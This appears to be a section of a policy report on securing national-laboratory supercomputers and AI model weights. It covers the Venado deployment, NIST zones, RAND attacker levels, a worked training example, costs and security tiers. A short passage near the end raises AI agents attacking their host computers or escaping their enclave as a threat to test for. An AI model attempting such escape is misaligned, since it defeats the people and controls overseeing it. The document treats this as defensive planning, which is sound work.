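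Agents can also help defenders by searching code for flaws, testing a system repeatedly and reading more logs than any analyst could. Gil therefore wants to use the most powerful AI available for defence as well as for simulated attacks. The benefit depends on whether laboratories can repair flaws as fast as agents find them, and the department's auditors have found known flaws that sites left unrepaired for a year.

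### The programme in late 2026

By its first anniversary the mission had 297 research projects and 33 scientific challenges. Its first new AI supercomputer, Lux, came online at Oak Ridge in less than a year. The March call drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as any comparable call by the department. In October the department announced another $159 million for larger projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

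The mission's funding is less certain. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress has not yet agreed on a budget, so the department and its laboratories are operating at fiscal 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil said that funding was limiting the mission's impact. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he also disputed claims that his office was diverting other research money to the mission.

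A tight budget will make it harder to prioritise security. Gil is asking Congress for more investment, and has named datasets and scientific instruments as needing work. Better monitoring would compete with both for funding, and its benefits would be hard to see in a year without a security incident. But it would be easier to add now than after hundreds of teams have built their work around the present system.

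The small projects that began in 2026 face a review after six to nine months, and only a few will advance to awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department plans another competition in fiscal 2027. It could make a minimum level of cybersecurity a condition of funding at either point.

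## What a security-first national laboratory would need

Since 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory has run an OpenAI reasoning model under strict security, on a supercomputer that serves only the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. This system is a useful starting point for working out what an entire security-first laboratory would need and how much it would cost.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

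Los Alamos National Laboratory's supercomputer, Venado, opened in April 2024 and spent its first year on subjects such as new materials, disease treatment and energy grids. The laboratory had always planned to move it to a secure network afterwards, according to its *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). In January 2025 the laboratory announced that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* names Microsoft as a partner in the work.

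OpenAI's representatives brought the weights of the model, o3, to Los Alamos that May. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, they carried the weights in locked metal briefcases and came with armed guards. Venado moved to a classified network within the next few months. Vox dates the move to August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote on 28 August that it had happened "earlier this year".

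Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia now use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. They use it to study subjects such as the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI also said that some of its researchers, who hold security clearances, would review how the laboratories used its models.

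Little is public about how Los Alamos protects the weights. Vox reports that its computers form a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so a thief would probably need an insider's help. Public accounts don't cover whether the weights stay encrypted on disk, how many administrators could copy them, or how quickly anyone would notice. The laboratory has good reason to keep such details secret, but outsiders can't judge the protection without them.

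Security was a condition of access because Los Alamos and OpenAI both had something to lose. Los Alamos could not let a model process weapons data on an open network, and OpenAI could have refused to give its weights to a laboratory it didn't trust. In most open research, nobody has such leverage. The outside users who would suffer from a break-in have little say in how a computing centre runs its login servers.

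Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, is weak evidence about what would work in open research. Its users all belong to three laboratories whose staff are used to clearances and secrecy, while the Genesis Mission has projects at 369 institutions. Los Alamos also received a finished model, so it began with one set of weights to guard. A team that trains its own model has another set to guard each time it saves a snapshot. No theft from Venado has been made public, but the government might well not disclose one.

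### The four zones of a supercomputer

An open laboratory can separate the parts of a supercomputer without closing the whole machine. NIST's 2024 guide, SP 800-223 (Guo et al.), sets out the standard way to do this, dividing the machine into four zones.

| Zone | Purpose | Who may enter | Typical threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Handles logins and data transfers; the only zone connected to outside networks | All users and administrators | Stolen or guessed passwords |
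| Management | Schedules jobs and configures the other zones | Administrators only | Takeover of the whole system |
| Computing | Runs the jobs | Users, but only on nodes the scheduler has given them | One user spying on another |
| Data storage | Holds the files | Administrators only; users reach their files from other zones | Theft, deletion or alteration of data |

The rules on who may enter come from NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), the draft of a companion document, SP 800-234. An overlay adapts the general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. The final version came out on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. Like the draft, it tailors 60 controls, according to the summary by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026). Ian Lee, the critic of the Genesis Mission's security, is one of its 17 authors.

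The draft adds one control, a limit on simultaneous sessions, to the 287 that NIST considers suitable for systems of moderate importance. It gives no special guidance for 228 of these 288 controls, so nearly four-fifths apply to a supercomputer just as they do to an office network. This weakens the argument that supercomputers are too unusual for ordinary security. But the other 60 include some of the most awkward to apply, such as logging and malware scanning.

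Zones are useful because permission to enter one need not carry over to the next. Under the draft, administrators reach the management zone through an approved gateway, on a path that ordinary users don't share. Somebody with a stolen user account, like the intruders of 2020, would have another barrier to cross. Guo and colleagues also recommend several physically separate networks, so that a problem on one doesn't automatically spread to the others. Poor configuration can undo these protections, for example if staff let a computer outside the boundary connect directly to the file system. An attacker who controls that computer then controls every file.

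Logging is harder, because thousands of nodes working on one job may each record the same event, and the volume can slow the machine or fill the log server. NIST therefore suggests keeping the most detailed logs for the management zone, followed by the access zone, with less detail for storage and computing. This is sensible for most science, but model weights sit in the storage zone, so a laboratory with valuable weights should probably make an exception and log every attempt to read them.

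### Which attackers to plan for

A centre could apply all 288 controls and still not know whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service, because NIST does not match its baseline to a particular attacker. RAND, an American research institute, tried to do this for AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. The report defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should usually be able to stop.

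| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
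| 5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* says that level 5 was out of reach at the time and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The levels rate protection against theft, so they are a poor guide for a model that its owner intends to publish, for which tampering is the bigger risk.

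Publicly funded research spans most of this range of security levels. Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that unreleased weights are especially attractive to states that lag behind in AI. That would put the weights at level 4 or 5. The intruders who entered European centres in 2020 seem to have relied heavily on stolen keys and published flaws, so level 2 or 3 might have been enough for many of those centres.

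### One training job, from login to export

Suppose a national laboratory and a university are training a model to predict new battery materials. The model has a trillion weights, the largest size the Genesis platform's designers have in mind. The team is using a company's unpublished measurements and plans to release the model after testing it.

A doctoral student signs in through the access zone with a second proof of identity that resists phishing. The system issues a certificate that gives access only to this project's files and, as at Britain's Isambard-AI, expires within a day.

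The student then needs software. The nodes that run the job cannot download anything from the internet, so the student chooses from a store of approved packages and containers. The system checks who supplied each container and scans it for known flaws. Guo and colleagues warn that a container can hide insecure software from auditing tools. They add that programs built with a supercomputer's own libraries often run faster than containers, so avoiding containers may improve both security and speed.

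When a company's measurements arrive, the laboratory computes a hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The job that uses the files gets a read-only copy. The laboratory also encrypts the files with their own key, because encrypting a whole file system does not separate one user from another. With a separate key for each user or group, even an administrator cannot read the data without the key.

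The scheduler gives the job a set of nodes, and the student can enter only those. When the job ends, the system clears the graphics chips, checks the nodes' basic software and restarts them, so the next user can't recover fragments of the model. While the job runs, an intruder with full control of a node might still read the weights from memory. Confidential computing, which keeps data inside a protected part of the hardware during use, makes this much harder. The leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it the fourth most important AI security priority. They ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights, which is not yet standard equipment, eighth.

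The training job saves a snapshot of the model every few hours. At two bytes per weight, each copy of a model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, so 20 snapshots would leave 40 terabytes to guard. The team keeps the latest few snapshots in one monitored store and deletes the rest.

Finally, the model has to leave through a transfer node in the access zone, where a second person approves the export. The laboratory can also limit the transfer speed. At 100 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the weights in less than three minutes. At 10 megabytes per second, it would take more than two days, which gives staff a chance to notice. But a climate group with 40 terabytes of ordinary results would need 46 days at that speed, so the limit makes sense only for stores that contain valuable weights. The team publishes the model's hash along with the model so that users can check their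 copies.

NIST's guidance supports most of these steps. The second approver and the speed limit are additions based on the size of the weights and the harm a single copy could do. An intruder who beats one control still has to get past others, but an administrator who holds the project's key and can also approve exports would get past several at once. The laboratory should therefore give those two powers to different people.

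### Who needs the power to insist

A laboratory could buy all this equipment and still switch parts of it off when a deadline approached. The organisational proposals are meant to prevent that.

Security staff would have to join the design team from the start. The Rudman panel made this case in 1999, and Lee makes it again for the Genesis Mission. When the American Science Cloud was still a proposal, CSIS asked its designers to give security the same weight as data sharing. It also called for rigorous approval and identity checks before anyone could join the cloud, and for keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

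This work would fit naturally into a project already under way at Los Alamos, which is designing two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, with their suppliers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia (NNSA, 2026). In its announcement, NNSA praises the machines' speed, memory and efficiency but doesn't mention how the partners will secure them. A press release is weak evidence of what engineers discuss, but it shows which results the agency wanted to advertise.

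The security budget would need protection from managers with other priorities. A separate budget line, which the Rudman panel wanted and the Office of Science has, can still be too small once a laboratory buys a bigger machine. Setting aside a fixed share of each machine's price to protect it would solve that problem. None of the proposals includes this, but the US spy satellite agency did something similar when it paid for most security from each satellite's budget.

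Someone would also need the authority to delay a launch. This goes further than the Rudman panel's model, which gave a security official a vote equal to any programme manager's. A security-first approach requires this authority by definition, because without it the laboratory could launch before meeting its security requirements. The power needs limits, or a cautious official could delay everything. The security chief could, for example, stop a launch for 30 days by giving written reasons, after which the laboratory's director could overrule the decision, also in writing. A director who did so would be clearly responsible for any breach.

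The Rudman panel also wanted the operating contractor's fee to depend on security. A separate minimum grade for cybersecurity would achieve this better than Fermilab's formula, in which good grades in other areas can offset a failing grade for security.

Outsiders would test the laboratory's defences. In the field-wide agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in 2026, protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance, and specifications for top-quality red-teaming ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells both services. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias, and the advice is sound in principle, since a contractor testing its own defences would have an interest in a flattering result. The testers would have to report to the government as well as to the contractor to be useful.

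Sharing incident reports is one of the few priorities that ranked high on both of the agenda's lists, second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. CSIS urged Congress to renew the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information before it expired, because the law protects companies from liability when they pass on warnings. CSIS also wants the government to classify leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them faster access to official intelligence about attacks. This classification would help suppliers such as OpenAI more than the laboratories, which already belong to the government.

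The agenda's fifth most cost-effective priority is to study how an advanced AI system might attack the computers that host it, a threat the Rudman panel had no reason to consider. A laboratory that runs hundreds of agents would need to test whether they could escape their enclave, as well as whether outsiders could break in.

The rankings are experts' opinions about value for money. They don't measure how many break-ins each proposal would prevent.

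### What it would cost

Scientists usually complain that security slows their computing. Guo and colleagues observe that users of high-performance computing (HPC) may value security only if it does not significantly slow the system. They describe the slowdowns from encryption, scanning and cleaning nodes but give no measurements, so a laboratory would have to test its own workloads.

Simple arithmetic shows that the cost of cleaning depends heavily on the kind of job. Suppose that clearing and restarting a node takes ten minutes after each job:

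| Length of job | Share of the node's time lost to cleaning |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25% |
| 4 hours | 4% |
| 1 day | 0.7% |
| 1 week | 0.1% |

Cleaning would therefore add a lot of overhead for a student testing code but almost none for a team training a large model, and that team also has more to protect.

Delay is costly because supercomputers age quickly. Vox reports that one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and now lasts about three to five years at Los Alamos, down from five or six. A hypothetical machine that costs $200 million and lasts four years costs $50 million a year. If its launch slips by a month, the laboratory loses about $4 million of computing, the same as if the machine ran 2 per cent slower for its whole life. Security staff may prevent this loss by raising problems at the design stage.

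The next table gives a rough yearly budget for protecting this whole machine. Keeping one analyst on watch at all hours requires about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and each person can cover about 34 of them after holidays, illness and training. All the figures are invented, including the cost of $250,000 a year for each employee.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Five analysts, for one on watch at all times | $1.25 million |
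| Four security engineers | $1 million |
| Independent tests | $0.75 million |
| 4 per cent of computing lost to cleaning nodes | $2 million |
| One month's delay at launch, spread over four years | $1 million |
| Total | $6 million |

That is 12 per cent of the machine's yearly cost. If the programme cut the yearly chance of a break-in by ten percentage points, like the control in the first section's example, it would be worth buying only if a break-in would cost more than $60 million. A break-in at a laboratory with an unreleased frontier model could easily cost more than that, but one at many open-science centres probably would not.

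Isolating a computer also disrupts the work of the people it shuts out. Vox reports that moving Venado to the classified network cut off a number of scientific projects, and that this was a big reason for building Mission and Vision. One of the new machines will be used for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory expected a new AI machine for basic research in 2026, but NNSA now expects to have Mission and Vision fully working in 2027 and 2028. Depending on which comes first, the scientists who lost Venado may wait between about one and a half and three and a half years for a replacement, which is a large part of a supercomputer's life. NNSA does not attribute the later dates to security. The scientists may also have found time on other machines, and the laboratory had never promised them permanent access to Venado.

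Some researchers at Los Alamos think slow procedures themselves endanger national security. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) complain that defence scientists can hardly use the most powerful models for many important needs, mainly because they lack computers and because policy and procurement move too slowly. They want a new organisation within the laboratories that is insulated from these barriers. A security-first approach could easily add to the delays, because every new model or software repair for a closed network may need its own couriers and approvals. As a result, flaws can remain unfixed for longer on an isolated machine than on a connected one.

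Generous and colleagues ask for stronger operational security and for an air-gapped machine on which to study AI systems that escape human control, but they object to procedures that slow everything equally. A laboratory could address much of their complaint by approving a type of system once and letting later projects reuse that approval, instead of reviewing each project from scratch.

The effect on collaborators is the hardest drawback to estimate. Security measures range from a second proof of identity at login, which excludes almost nobody, to a classified network, which excludes nearly all foreign partners and most American academics. There are no good figures for the measures in between, such as background checks or a ban on taking data home. A laboratory could collect some by recording how many applicants withdraw during vetting, how long approval takes and how many projects move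 to a less secure machine. The number of projects that move matters most, because their data ends up on the less secure machine too.

### Matching protection to the project

A laboratory does not have to protect everything equally, which is the best reply to most of these objections. The Genesis platform already has to work in open, restricted and classified environments, and NIST lets operators adapt its overlay to their needs.

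Those three environments leave a gap for large unreleased models. Such a model may contain no classified information, but a restricted system designed for patient records may be too weak to stop a state from stealing its weights. The next table therefore adds a "closed" tier for unclassified models whose weights are valuable in themselves. The tiers and the RAND levels beside them are suggestions for discussion, since neither RAND nor NIST has assigned such projects to them.

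| Project | Main thing to lose | Tier | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that sorts public galaxy images, for publication | Correct results | Open | 2 |
| Battery model trained on a company's measurements | The company's secrets | Restricted | 3 |
| Model that writes cancer reports from patient records | Patients' privacy | Restricted | 3 |
| Model that finds weak points in a real power grid | Information useful to saboteurs | Restricted or closed | 3 or 4 |
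| General science model with a trillion weights, not for release | The weights | Closed | 4 |
| Commercial model on loan to an open laboratory | The supplier's weights | Closed | 4 |
| Model trained on nuclear test data | Weapons secrets | Classified | 5 |

The open tier still needs secure logins, prompt patching, hashes and backups, because an altered galaxy catalogue could mislead astronomers for years. It does not need export limits or background checks. Most projects would probably belong in this tier, just as most activities at Los Alamos turned out to be low risk during the 2004 stoppage.

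A project's tier can change. The battery model starts as restricted because of the company's measurements, and its trillion weights may justify the closed tier if the team hasn't yet decided whether to release them. Once the team has tested and published the model, the weights can move to the open tier, while the measurements stay where they are. A commercial model may move down more gradually, as newer models make its weights less valuable.

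A model that designs proteins is harder to classify. All its training data may be public and its developers may want to publish it, which would normally make it open. But if the finished model could help someone create a dangerous virus, early theft could do great harm. Before training such a model, the laboratory would have to decide whether to release it, or else keep it closed until tests show what it can do.

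Tiering also saves money. Suppose a fifth of the hypothetical machine becomes a closed enclave and the rest opens on time with ordinary protection. The analysts, engineers and tests still cost $3 million a year, but cleaning and delay now affect only the enclave, so their cost falls from $3 million to $600,000 and the total falls to $3.6 million. If the enclave held nearly everything worth stealing, it would pay for itself once a break-in there cost more than $36 million.

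These savings depend on real separation between the tiers. An enclave that shares its management network and storage with the open tier protects very little, because an intruder could cross from one to the other. CSIS also argues that if commercial AI work and nuclear research share computers, the government might mistake an attempt to steal a company's model for preparations for an attack on the nuclear arsenal, and respond far more aggressively. Separate hardware would reduce both that risk and the risk of theft.

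The laboratory would also need someone to choose each project's tier. A project's leader will tend to prefer the open tier because it is faster, while a security officer, who is blamed for breaches but gets no credit for discoveries, will tend to choose the strictest. It would be better for a manager responsible for both security and research results to make the decision, record the reasons, and set a date for reviewing them.

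The analysts and engineers cost about the same for one sensitive project as for twenty. A small university centre could hardly afford a team of nine for a single closed project, and would do better to send the project to a laboratory that already has such a team.
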